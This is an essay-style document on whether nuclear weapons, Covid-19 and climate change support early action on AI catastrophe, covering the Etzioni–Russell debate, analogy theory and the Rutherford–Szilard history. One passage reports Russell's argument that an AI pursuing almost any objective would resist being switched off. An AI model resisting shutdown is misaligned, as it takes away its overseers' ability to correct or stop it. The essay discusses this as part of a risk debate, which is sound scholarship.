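# Nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change as arguments for early action on AI catastrophe

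## The argument and its three historical cases

People who want early action against catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) often cite three historical cases: the atomic bomb, which leading physicists had thought out of reach; the Covid-19 pandemic, for which many governments had prepared badly; and climate change, where decades passed between the first scientific warnings and any serious policy. The comparisons mostly concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Early action here means research, preparation or restraint that begins before the harm occurs and before experts agree that it will. Critics reply that AI differs from all three cases in important ways, or that advocates have picked the cases that suit them. The dispute matters in practice because people already justify proposals for governing AI by what they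 think AI is like, as RAND, an American policy research institute, has observed.

An exchange from 2016 contains most of the elements of the argument. In September, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that few experts see AI as a threat to humanity. He was answering the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* warned of disastrous consequences and urged researchers to start on the problem well in advance. Etzioni's evidence was a one-question survey, and AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the figures. The AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, asked 193 of its fellows when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence". Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never. Etzioni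 considered anything more than 25 years away to be beyond the foreseeable horizon, and inferred that his respondents saw no threat.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied within weeks in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, then drawn a conclusion about how dangerous it was. Bostrom had asked the 100 most-cited researchers in the field about the danger, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. Bostrom's argument also did not assume that superintelligence was close.

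Dafoe and Russell wrote that if a danger more than 25 years away deserves no attention, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They answered Etzioni's complaint that pessimists forget the benefits of AI by saying that the prospect of cheap electricity is no reason to stop working on reactor meltdowns. They cited Chernobyl to suggest that it may be unwise to call a powerful technology free of risk, and the physicist Ernest Rutherford's 1933 dismissal of atomic energy to suggest that it may be equally unwise to say such a technology will never arrive. In a response dated 2 November, Etzioni apologised for a personal remark about Bostrom that he had quoted and agreed that claims about AI risk should rest on data, but he did not address the comparisons with climate change and nuclear power.

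Nuclear weapons are the oldest of the three cases in the wider debate. Rutherford called the hope of power from atoms "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard had conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Less than twelve years later, the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Covid-19 is the most recent case. Health specialists had warned of a new pandemic for years before the disease appeared in late 2019, yet many governments lacked workable plans and enough tests and masks. A reader comment under *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, an online catalogue of such comparisons, quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who compared the situation with AI to the weeks when lockdowns were clearly coming but ordinary life went on.

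Climate change unfolded much more slowly. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much changes in atmospheric carbon dioxide would alter the Earth's temperature. Governments adopted a framework treaty in 1992, but global emissions kept rising for decades.

### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from historical analogy starts from known similarities between a past case, the source, and a present one, the target. It concludes that the target probably also has some further feature of the source, or one like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives this general form. Here the source is nuclear weapons, Covid-19 or climate change, and the target is advanced AI. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and known differences between the cases count against it. Kenny Easwaran, in a review of Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning*,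 remarks that analogies are much weaker than deductive or statistical arguments. People therefore use them, he says, in fields they do not yet understand well, and the future of AI is one of these.

The strength of an analogy depends on how the shared features relate to the feature being inferred, not on how many there are. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that the shared features must be causally relevant to the inferred feature in the source case, and that the target case must not have been shown to lack the source's essential properties and causes. Bartha's 2010 account similarly requires a clear link in the source between the shared features and the inferred one, and no critical difference that would prevent the same kind of link from holding in the target. Bartha also accepts non-causal links, such as a mathematical proof, but for a handful of historical events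 a causal link is usually the only kind available.

An example from astrobiology shows why the requirement matters. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so by analogy simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is bitterly cold today, as Antarctica is, but it was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago. Cold hinders life, and the Antarctic microbes survive in spite of it, so the cold makes life on present-day Mars less likely. Ancient Mars is therefore the better candidate, although counting similarities to Antarctica would favor present-day Mars.

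The same check changes which similarities between AI and the bomb are worth mentioning. A few well-funded laboratories built the bomb, and a few build the most capable AI systems. That similarity may affect whether a small number of parties could agree on controls, but it has hardly any bearing on whether AI is dangerous. The comparison with Rutherford depends on whether sceptics about AI err for the same reason he did, by judging all future methods by those of the day. Etzioni (2017), in the public lecture *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, reasoned in a comparable way when he reminded his audience that AlphaGo, the program that had beaten a Go champion the year before, could neither play poker nor cross a street. The Rutherford comparison has some force against that argument, but much less against a sceptic whose reasons do not depend on the limits of existing systems.

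Some historical comparisons test whether an argument about AI is conssistent, while others use the past to predict what AI will do. Dafoe and Russell's remark about meltdowns is a test of consistency. It applies the reasoning "the benefits are large, so leave the risks alone" to nuclear power, where it clearly fails. This works even if reactors and AI have nothing in common. People often confuse the two kinds of comparison. The blog Astral Codex Ten once mocked the idea that AI's present harms make its future ones unimportant, by imagining someone who says nobody need fear famine in 2100 because climate change already feeds wildfires. A commenter quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* objected that warming now leads to more warming later by the same process, whereas narrow AI need not lead to superintelligence. That would be a good objection if the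 blog had used climate change to predict what AI will do, but it doesn't answer a point about consistency.

### The general argument

Advocates rarely set the whole argument out in order. Put as premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. Advanced AI could do severe and perhaps irreversible harm.
2. Neither the absence of such harm so far nor the doubts of experts rule it out.
3. An adequate response has a long lead time, meaning the time needed to prepare it and put it in place.
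4. Waiting for certainty would probably cost more than acting early.
5. Therefore people should act now.

Advocates of early action use historical cases to support the argument's premises. They cite Chernobyl and Hiroshima as evidence that powerful technologies can do great harm, and Rutherford's error as evidence that expert doubt about a technology is unreliable. They cite Covid-19 and climate change as evidence that preparation takes a long time and that delay does harm.

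Premise 4 carries the most weight, and a little arithmetic shows what it contains. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if people wait, *q* the probability if they act early, *L* the loss from the catastrophe, and *C* the extra cost of acting early, including any benefits of AI that people give up or postpone. On a simple reckoning of expected costs, early action is worthwhile when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

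Advocates do not need to show that catastrophe is likely, because a very large *L* can justify action even when *p* is small. But a large *L* does not justify action if *p* and *q* are equal. Ben Garfinkel made this objection in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference. He granted that AI may change the world enormously, but argued that this does not necessarily make early work on it a good way to influence the outcome. Electricity and the steam engine also changed the world, and it is hard to imagine what anyone could have done at the start of either to make a lasting and foreseeable improvement. Rutherford's mistake does not answer this objection, because it concerns whether a technology will arrive. An answer has to show that early action on a comparable danger made a difference, or would have.

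Most of the harms at issue are speculative, meaning that they have never occurred and no agreed model gives their probability. Such harms may be likely or unlikely. Catastrophe from superintelligence is speculative in this sense. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* notes that Hiroshima and Nagasaki demonstrated the horrors of nuclear war, and that nothing similar has demonstrated the potential existential threats of AI. Estimates of the risk rest on judgement, and they disagree. *Will AI end everything?*, a 2023 talk that offers its own figure, is subtitled "A guide to guessing". According to Built In's *Could AI Achieve Superintelligence?*, *The Economist* asked 15 AI experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, about the risk of extinction, and the AI experts' estimates were almost ten times as high.

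By this definition, only one of the three cases, nuclear weapons, was speculative beforehand. In 1933 nobody had seen a nuclear explosion or could calculate the chance of one. Pandemics, by contrast, had killed millions within living memory before 2019, and by the 1990s climate scientists were using shared models that gave ranges for future warming. The failures over Covid-19 and climate change show that governments can be slow to act even on dangers that specialists understand fairly well. They do not show how much weight to give a danger for which the evidence is still thin.

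### Four conclusions

A speaker who cites nuclear weapons or pandemics may be arguing that AI catastrophe cannot be dismissed, that it is probable, that work to prevent it must start now, or that governments should copy a particular past policy. Speakers often shift between these claims, but historical evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

The claim that nobody can dismiss an AI catastrophe needs the least support from the historical comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes two meanings of "plausible": that an idea deserves to be taken seriously, or that it has a certain degree of probability. Its example of the first, more modest meaning comes from pharmacology. In 1934 Schaumann noticed that meperidine, a compound chemically similar to morphine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He conjectured that it might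 also kill pain. The similarity was enough to justify testing the conjecture, and the tests confirmed it. Similarly, Rutherford's case alone is enough to refute the rule that one may ignore whatever leading experts call remote. But someone could use his case equally well to defend a perpetual-motion machine, so an advocate also needs some independent reason to think the harm possible. Dafoe and Russell's reason is that an optimising system more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives may act unpredictably, and its actions may be irreversible.

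To show that the catastrophe is probable, an advocate needs either a mechanism that works the same way in the historical case and in AI, or a count of how often such fears come true. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* warns that anyone who uses analogies to establish a base rate must cover the whole class of cases instead of picking favourable ones. For AI, that class would have to include false alarms, where warnings led to costly action against a harm that was absent or far smaller than feared, and every time experts correctly called something impossible. Three famous disasters cannot supply a rate, and Dafoe and Russell did not try to get one from them. They used Bostrom's survey for a probability instead.

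The claim that work must start now is about timing, so it needs a different kind of analogy. The historical case and AI must be alike in that, by the time the danger is plain to everyone, it is too late to prepare. The harms can differ in nature and need not be probable. Researchers have treated urgency as separate from possibility. Dafoe collaborated on a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers that drew 352 responses, which AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) documents and Slate Star Codex discusses. Many accepted that an argument for AI risk pointed to a real problem, but 63 per cent rated work on it at that time as less valuable than work on other problems in the field.

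Etzioni later defended a view of this sort. According to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum summary, he expected signs such as fully self-driving cars and AI doctors to appear first, like canaries falling ill in a coal mine, so people would know when to start worrying. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord also starts from the premise that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, but he concludes that plans should cover both early and late arrival and that nobody should wait for certainty. Ord's policy is better unless the signs are reliable and leave enough time to respond.

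Copying a past policy requires a closer likeness to AI than any other use of a historical case, because the conditions that made the policy work have to hold again. Wired-Gov's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had both proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and it rejects the parallel. *Analysis of key AI analogies*, a study of seven common comparisons, concludes that no precedent closely matches AI across the fifty or more characteristics that matter for governing it. This is a strong reason not to copy a whole policy, but it doesn't undermine the claim that experts can be wrong, which may need only one shared characteristic. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, draws a similar line between transferring a policy and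 learning from one. Pandemic policy raises the same difficulty. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* points out that pandemic plans can rely on mandatory disease reporting and established bodies that receive the reports, while AI policy would first have to build such institutions.

### Research, preparation and restraint

"Act now" can also refer to research, preparation or restraint. Research means finding out how the danger might arise and how to prevent it. Preparation means putting in place the plans, laws, equipment and institutions that a response would use. Restraint means slowing, limiting or stopping the development of the technology. The three differ greatly in cost, in who pays and in how easily people can reverse them if the fear proves unfounded, so a historical comparison has to meet a different standard to justify each one.

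Research is usually the cheapest form of early action, and it was what Dafoe and Russell asked for. Their reply ends by inviting readers to support work on a problem that the mathematician Norbert Wiener stated in 1960 and that nobody had yet solved. Still, earlier is not always better. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord set out considerations on each side. People working far ahead of a danger cannot yet see what form it will take and may solve the wrong problem. But some work has to be done in sequence, so adding people later cannot make up for a late start, and a field's direction is easier to change while the field is young. Ord favoured spending the early years on setting that direction and building the capacity to do more.

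A person can reject the alarm about AI and still support preparation. In his 2017 lecture, Etzioni called for an "off" switch on every AI system and for regulation of AI applications, such as cars and toys, but not of research. He opposed a moratorium because China had declared its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, and he thought it would be dangerous for the United States to slow down. Covid-19 mainly supports the kind of action he accepted. Stocks of masks, testing capacity and rehearsed plans would have helped in 2020 without requiring anyone to give up a technology.

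Restraint needs its own justification, because holding back a useful technology also does harm. Bostrom, whose book had done so much to spread the alarm, makes this point in a later paper against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who hold that everyone will die if anyone builds AI that matches or exceeds general human ability. He writes that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, since ageing and disease will kill everyone now alive and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Those lives belong in *C* in the inequality above. Restraint also requires agreement among the people who would have to hold back. The computer scientist Bart Selman contrasted AI with the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on limits for recombinant DNA experiments, and noted that AI researchers had no consensus on what to do. Climate change is the most relevant of the three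 historical cases to proposals for slowing AI, because it is the one in which the missing action was mainly restraint, in burning fossil fuels. The comparison is incomplete, though, because a country that cuts its emissions can replace coal with another source of power, while nobody has yet named a substitute for superintelligence that would deliver the benefits Bostrom has in mind.

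## Rutherford, Szilard and the weight of expert dismissal

An expert dismissal is a confident statement by leading specialists that a feared or hoped-for development is impossible or remote. Advocates of early action on AI have cited Rutherford's dismissal since at least 2014, usually as an error that Szilard exposed within a day. The episode lasted almost twelve years and supports a narrower conclusion than that summary does.

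### From the remark to the bomb

In the early 1900s, Rutherford and Frederick Soddy found that radioactive elements turn into other elements and give off energy in the process. Soddy came to believe that people might one day use this energy. H. G. Wells took up the idea in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, in which a scientist learns to release atomic energy in 1933. *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split* (Cartwright, 2024) traces the discoveries that followed. In 1932, at Rutherford's Cambridge laboratory, James Chadwick discovered the neutron, and John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. That May, according to New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*, a Sunday newspaper promised readers "limitless energy" and cited Rutherford as its authority.

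On 11 September 1933 Rutherford spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. According to the next morning's *Times*, he said that a single collision might yield far more energy than the proton supplied, but "on the average we could not expect ...". He said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine".

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Nazi Germany, read the report in London. He later said that the idea of a nuclear chain reaction came to him as he was crossing a street. If he could find an element that would split when it absorbed one neutron and release two, a large enough mass of it could sustain the reaction.

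A chain reaction is a process in which each event sets off more events of the same kind. Protons were a poor way to start one because nuclei, which are also positively charged, repel them, and because every new collision needed another proton from the accelerator. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If a nucleus also releases neutrons when it splits, those neutrons can split other nuclei and keep the reaction going. Let *k* be the average number of new splits that each split causes. Starting from one split, generation *n* contains *k*ⁿ splits. The reaction dies out when *k* is below 1, runs steadily when *k* equals 1, as in a reactor, and grows when *k* is above 1. With *k* = 2, the eightieth generation contains 2⁸⁰ splits, or about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Neutrons that escape through the surface are lost to the reaction, so a lump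 of material can be too small to explode. Szilard described the minimum mass needed to sustain the reaction, called the critical mass, in a 1934 patent application, which he took care to keep secret.

Szilard still had no element that would sustain a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome began bombarding uranium with neutrons in 1934 and split it, but they thought they were making new, heavier elements. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested the same year that the nucleus might be breaking into large pieces, but she offered no proof and had little influence. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out within weeks that the nucleus had split in two, the process now called fission.

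A chain reaction also required fission to release spare neutrons, and early in 1939 nobody had seen any. Fermi, then at Columbia University, doubted that a chain reaction would work. Szilard recalled asking the physicist Isidor Rabi to pass on his concerns, and that Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" When he and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi said that there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons at Columbia. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published results on 18 March and 22 April, and the second paper reported a neutron count high enough for a chain reaction. The first reactor ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942, the date *The atomic bomb* (2026) gives for the first self-sustaining chain reaction,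 and the first bomb exploded in New Mexico in July 1945.

### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell first used the story against critics who regarded fear of AI as a myth. In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Lanier (2014) had compared belief in superintelligence to a religion. He thought cheap killer drones were a real danger but saw no need to worry about an AI running them, since no algorithm of the time was good enough. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested in the same discussion that the wait might last centuries. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, answered that sometimes only hours pass between an authority declaring something "impossible" and the insight that proves the authority wrong.

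In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) retold the story and drew a stronger moral. The problem of releasing nuclear energy, he wrote, "went from impossible to essentially solved" in less than a day, so it is foolhardy to bet against human ingenuity when the future is at stake. His targets included a report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, which claimed that superhuman robots were not "on the horizon or probably even possible". In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell complained that the report offered no argument for this claim, and asked what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

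The argument can be set out like this:

1. In 1933 a leading authority on the atom denied that anyone could draw useful power from it.
2. Szilard's idea overturned the denial within a day.
3. Experts who now deny that superintelligence is possible are in much the same position as Rutherford.
4. Their denials are therefore weak evidence, and it is prudent to prepare.

In 2014 Russell wrote that he needed only a convincing argument, not proof, that the possibility of AI being dangerous was more than infinitesimal. He based that argument on machines whose objectives do not match human values, and did not claim that the story of Rutherford and Szilard proves AI dangerous. In 2019 he thought it quite unlikely that superintelligence would arrive within the next few years.

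### What Rutherford denied

Whether the first premise holds depends on how much of the report one reads. Russell's 2019 version quotes the sentence about moonshine but omits the sentences before it, in which Rutherford was discussing collisions with protons. He was right about those. If one proton in a hundred million splits a lithium nucleus, each proton carries half a million electronvolts, and each split releases 17 million, the experimenter uses about three million times as much energy as the reaction releases. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, compares the method to making antimatter in a particle accelerator to fuel an engine. Europhysics News (2011) also accepts the remark as true of a single reaction, but adds that a chain reaction is different.

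But the last clause of the remark went beyond protons to "the transformation of the atoms" in general, and people at the time understood it that way. The journal *Nature* reported that hopes of power from atomic transmutation were "the merest moonshine". The New York *Herald Tribune* ran the headline "Atom Powered World Absurd, Scientists Told" (reproduced by Today in Science History, an online collection of quotations). A reader who trusted Rutherford's remark in 1933 would have formed a false belief, even though the physics behind it was sound. So a weaker form of the premise holds. Rutherford had good evidence against one method, and he or his reporters stretched it to cover every method.

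According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew there might be ways to harness nuclear energy, especially with neutrons, and that his public denials were a "quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a terrible new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* lends this some support, describing Rutherford as afraid that people would release the atom's energy before they had learned to live in peace.

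If Jenkin is right, the episode is an example of an expert hiding his opinion rather than making an error, and the lesson would be that specialists' public reassurances can be insincere. That would still be a reason to distrust expert denials, though not the one Russell gives. But the evidence about Rutherford's motive is indirect. His fear shows that he thought the release of atomic energy conceivable, not that he was misleading his audience in Leicester. A simpler possibility is that he wanted to correct the record, because a newspaper had used his name sixteen months earlier to promise limitless energy.

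### One day or twelve years

The second premise is the weakest. On 12 September Szilard had a mechanism but no known fuel for it. "Essentially solved" is hard to reconcile with his own account, which depends on the condition "if we could find an element". The discovery of fission came five years and three months after the speech, the first reactor more than nine years after it, and the first bomb almost twelve. Building the bomb also took far more than an idea. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the American effort at about 125,000 workers at its peak.

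Szilard himself nearly gave up. Richard Rhodes, whose history of the bomb Russell cites, writes that in December 1938 Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his secret patent, to suggest withdrawing it. His experiments had not found an element that could sustain a chain reaction, and he had not yet heard that fission had been discovered in Berlin. Nothing in the physics published up to that month contradicted Rutherford.

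Ingenuity alone could not have turned Szilard's idea into a working chain reaction. Whether a chain reaction is possible depends on how many neutrons a splitting nucleus releases, which nobody knew in 1933. If uranium had released fewer than one neutron per fission on average, it could not have sustained a chain reaction, however clever the idea. This is easy to forget when we already know about Hiroshima.

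Russell has a good reply in Ord's history, though. Between 1933 and the end of 1938, only two people are known to have thought of a neutron chain reaction, Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau. News of fission became public in January 1939, and Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility independently within about a week. By 29 April, the *New York Times* was writing about possible huge explosions and German officials were holding a secret meeting on fission. The discovery of fission had removed the basis for the expert consensus within days. The second premise is well supported if "within a day of the speech" is changed to "within a week of fission", and it still makes Russell's main point, that a field can look stuck until very shortly before it moves.

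The corrected version also changes what was surprising. Hahn was studying the chemistry of a puzzling product, not trying to prove Rutherford wrong or find Szilard's element, when he discovered fission. Physicists and chemists had been producing it in their own laboratories for four years without recognising it. For someone judging AI, the lesson is more that experts may not know which discovery they are missing, or whether they have already made it by accident, than that a clever person will find a way round any obstacle. That is a reason to be equally modest about denials and confident forecasts of success. Before December 1938, nobody had good reason to say that the missing discovery was five years away rather than fifty.

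### Known conditions and engineered ones

The third premise, that today's sceptics resemble Rutherford, needs an explanation of where his reasoning went wrong. In *Don't Worry*, Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks, draws one from a later dismissal, a 1940 *Scientific American* article called "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen". The article described French experiments on a large mass of uranium under water. Fission released neutrons, but they moved too fast to split many more nuclei, so the reaction faded out. The French team warned that this might be true only of its own set-up, but according to the article, most scientists thought it was very likely true in general.

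The experts were wrong because engineers can change the set-up. They can surround the uranium with a moderator, a material such as graphite that slows neutrons down, to build a reactor, or use a different material that fast neutrons split readily to build a bomb. Sandberg argues more generally that solid evidence against something under known conditions does not automatically carry over to other conditions. It carries over if nobody can change the conditions, if the result extrapolates smoothly to new ones, or if the danger depends on the thing shown to be impossible.

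Ord's history contains two more examples, both from teams that were trying to succeed. Soviet physicists considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator, calculated in 1940 that these would need enriched uranium, and concluded that a reactor was out of reach for the time being. Szilard had already solved the problem in July 1939 by proposing to set lumps of ordinary uranium in a lattice inside the moderator. The Soviet team found this solution only in 1943, after spies reported that the Americans and British were working with natural uranium. Wartime engineers in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also tried to separate uranium with centrifuges, but gave up on them as impractical. After the war, small teams made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes, and they were about fifty times as efficient as the other methods.

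Sandberg compares the 1940 article to the claim that AI is too unreliable to improve itself or carry out a harmful plan, so any such process will run down. This may be true of a given system, but it is an argument for safety only if nobody can build a more reliable one, and developers are working hard to do so. His example for the third condition is that AI may always make things up occasionally, but people do too and can still be dangerous.

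Sandberg's conditions set out what a denial needs to be convincing, but they do not show that a way round the obstacle exists, so a sceptic can accept them and remain sceptical. Physicists had an independent reason to think there might be a way to build the bomb, because radioactivity had shown that atoms contained the energy. Russell offers a comparable reason for AI, because the human brain shows that matter can be intelligent and there is no sign that it is the best possible arrangement. This makes it hard to flatly deny that superintelligence is possible, but leaves open how soon it might come and whether it would be harmful.

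Rutherford denied that a technology would work, whereas Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, denies that a working technology would harm people. An essay in UnHerd, a British online magazine, treats LeCun's remark that the idea of AI wiping out humanity is "preposterously ridiculous" as a successor to Rutherford's "moonshine". LeCun's reason, as Russell reports it, is that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless someone builds it in. Russell replies that a machine pursuing almost any objective will resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. The events of 1933 do not help to decide which of them is right.

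### How much a denial should count

Arthur C. Clarke turned the general suspicion of expert denials into a joking rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible and very probably wrong when he calls something impossible. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) applies the rule, half in jest, to Russell, a distinguished computer scientist who says that superintelligence is possible. Rutherford, who was 62 when he spoke in Leicester, also fits the rule. But its value as evidence depends on how many cases support it, and Clarke gave no count.

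Suppose someone gives a technology a 50 per cent chance of arriving, then hears the leading experts dismiss it. How far the estimate should fall depends on how often experts dismiss technologies that never arrive and how often they dismiss ones that do. If they dismiss 90 per cent of the former and 30 per cent of the latter, the estimate should fall to 25 per cent. If the rates are 90 and 80 per cent, it should fall only to about 47 per cent. Rutherford's case shows only that experts sometimes dismiss technologies that do arrive, which is consistent with a rate of either 30 or 80 per cent. Estimating the rate for technologies that never arrive would require counting the many failed predictions that experts rightly dismissed. The starting estimate of 50 per cent has to come from other evidence.

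The UnHerd essay tries to make its case without these figures. It points out that an educated person in the early 1930s could have found Soddy on one side and Rutherford on the other, with no way to judge between them. The right response, it argues, would have been serious uncertainty, which is frightening when it concerns a weapon that could destroy cities. This is a fair reply to someone who is sure that nothing will happen. But it doesn't give a probability, and a person can be seriously uncertain at 2 per cent or at 60, which may justify very different amounts of sacrifice.

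Fermi's doubts in 1939 may be more useful to an advocate of early action than Rutherford's remark. Fermi gave a chain reaction one chance in ten rather than calling it impossible, and Rabi answered that this was plenty, given what was at stake. Szilard recalled that Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while he himself thought it was to assume the worst and take precautions. A reasonable expert could have held either position. But Fermi could put a figure on his doubt because the question was narrow, and physicists at Columbia and in Paris answered it by measurement within weeks. No one has devised a comparable measurement for catastrophe from superintelligence, so anyone who wants a probability has to argue for it from what is known about AI.

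## What the physicists' early action achieved

Garfinkel objected that early work on a world-changing technology may do nothing to improve the outcome. Szilard looks like the best counterexample, because he foresaw the bomb in 1933 and spent twelve years trying to influence who built it and how they used it. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published a 72-page study of his case by Katja Grace. She asked whether Szilard deserved his reputation for predicting a disruptive technology years ahead and reducing its risk, and whether his case held any lessons for AI. She used primary and secondary sources and two interviews. MIRI's *New report* lists her five findings, with the warning that nobody had separately vetted them.

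One of the five findings is that Szilard predicted well. He said that a chain reaction was possible, that it could yield a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and that such bombs might matter in a war with Germany. The other four findings are about how he acted on these predictions, and they are much less favorable to him.

### The patent and the campaign for secrecy

Szilard handed his 1934 patent to the British Admiralty in 1936 because only a government office could keep it secret. Historians differ on what he wanted from it. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, describes it as an attempt to keep some control over how his work was used. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, tells Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that he thinks Szilard wanted officials to notice the idea and pay for research, since security and technical staff had to see any secret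 weapons patent. MIRI leaves the motive open and reports that the patent achieved neither aim. It could not keep the technology secret, because chemists in Berlin discovered fission without it, and the British military took no interest.

The officials had some excuse, since in 1934 nobody knew of a reaction to which the patent would apply. Wellerstein calls Szilard half crank and half visionary, and thinks nobody then had good reason to believe the idea would work. Szilard's preoccupation with it prepared him to recognise fission as the missing reaction. But others saw the same possibility within days of the news, so five years of thought gave him almost no lead in the physics.

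It gave him an earlier start on the question of what physicists should do. In 1935 he had proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He wrote that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

Szilard revived the plan after the discovery of fission. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Joliot-Curie that physicists might have to withhold results if fission released neutrons, and that a cable might follow. No cable came for weeks, and Fermi's own letter to Paris, sent two days after Szilard's, did not mention secrecy. The French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and they published. At Columbia, Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but Szilard and the physicist Edward Teller outvoted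 him, and he asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris. He proposed that physicists keep submitting papers to establish who had found what first, but that journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two leading British physicists agreed, as did a group in Washington. Even Niels Bohr, who doubted that a bomb would work or that secrecy would hold, drafted instructions for his institute in Copenhagen.

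Joliot-Curie refused in the first week of April. He believed in the open fellowship of scientists, and he and his colleagues could hardly imagine every laboratory keeping to an unprecedented pact not to publish, apparently devised by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, the French would lose the credit and perhaps the money they needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken press release had also led them to believe that the important facts were already leaking out in America. And they thought a bomb was many years off, if it ever came. Like Rutherford, they were right about the only method they had considered, which in their case was a bomb made from tons of natural uranium.

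Their paper of 22 April prompted the physicist George Thomson to warn the British government, and three German scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office in Berlin. Weart judges that the campaign very nearly succeeded before it "failed disastrously". But success may have been worth less than this suggests, because fission was already public and other laboratories could eventually have counted the neutrons themselves. French agreement would have gained some time, but probably not much.

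Szilard had more success in persuading physicists to keep results secret in 1940, once the war had changed people's minds. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes graphite a suitable moderator for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, but agreed when George Pegram, the head of the physics department, asked him to. German scientists later measured the absorption wrongly, gave up on graphite and came to depend on scarce heavy water. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper on the element now called plutonium. That June Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, began asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks American physicists were censoring themselves without any government order. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit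 that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier.

Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord gives a reason to doubt this. Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement for graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, which the Germans do not appear to have noticed. The Germans also worked out independently that plutonium could make a bomb, about two months after Turner wrote to Szilard. Secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when well-known names vanished from the journals. According to MIRI's summary, Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project on average, across the ways events might have gone. But they may have made little difference in the end, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

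### The letter to Roosevelt

In July 1939 Szilard feared that Germany would get uranium from the Belgian Congo. He went to Albert Einstein, who knew the Belgian queen, and the plan to warn Belgium grew into a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August and signed by Einstein. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, delivered it in October, and Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards.

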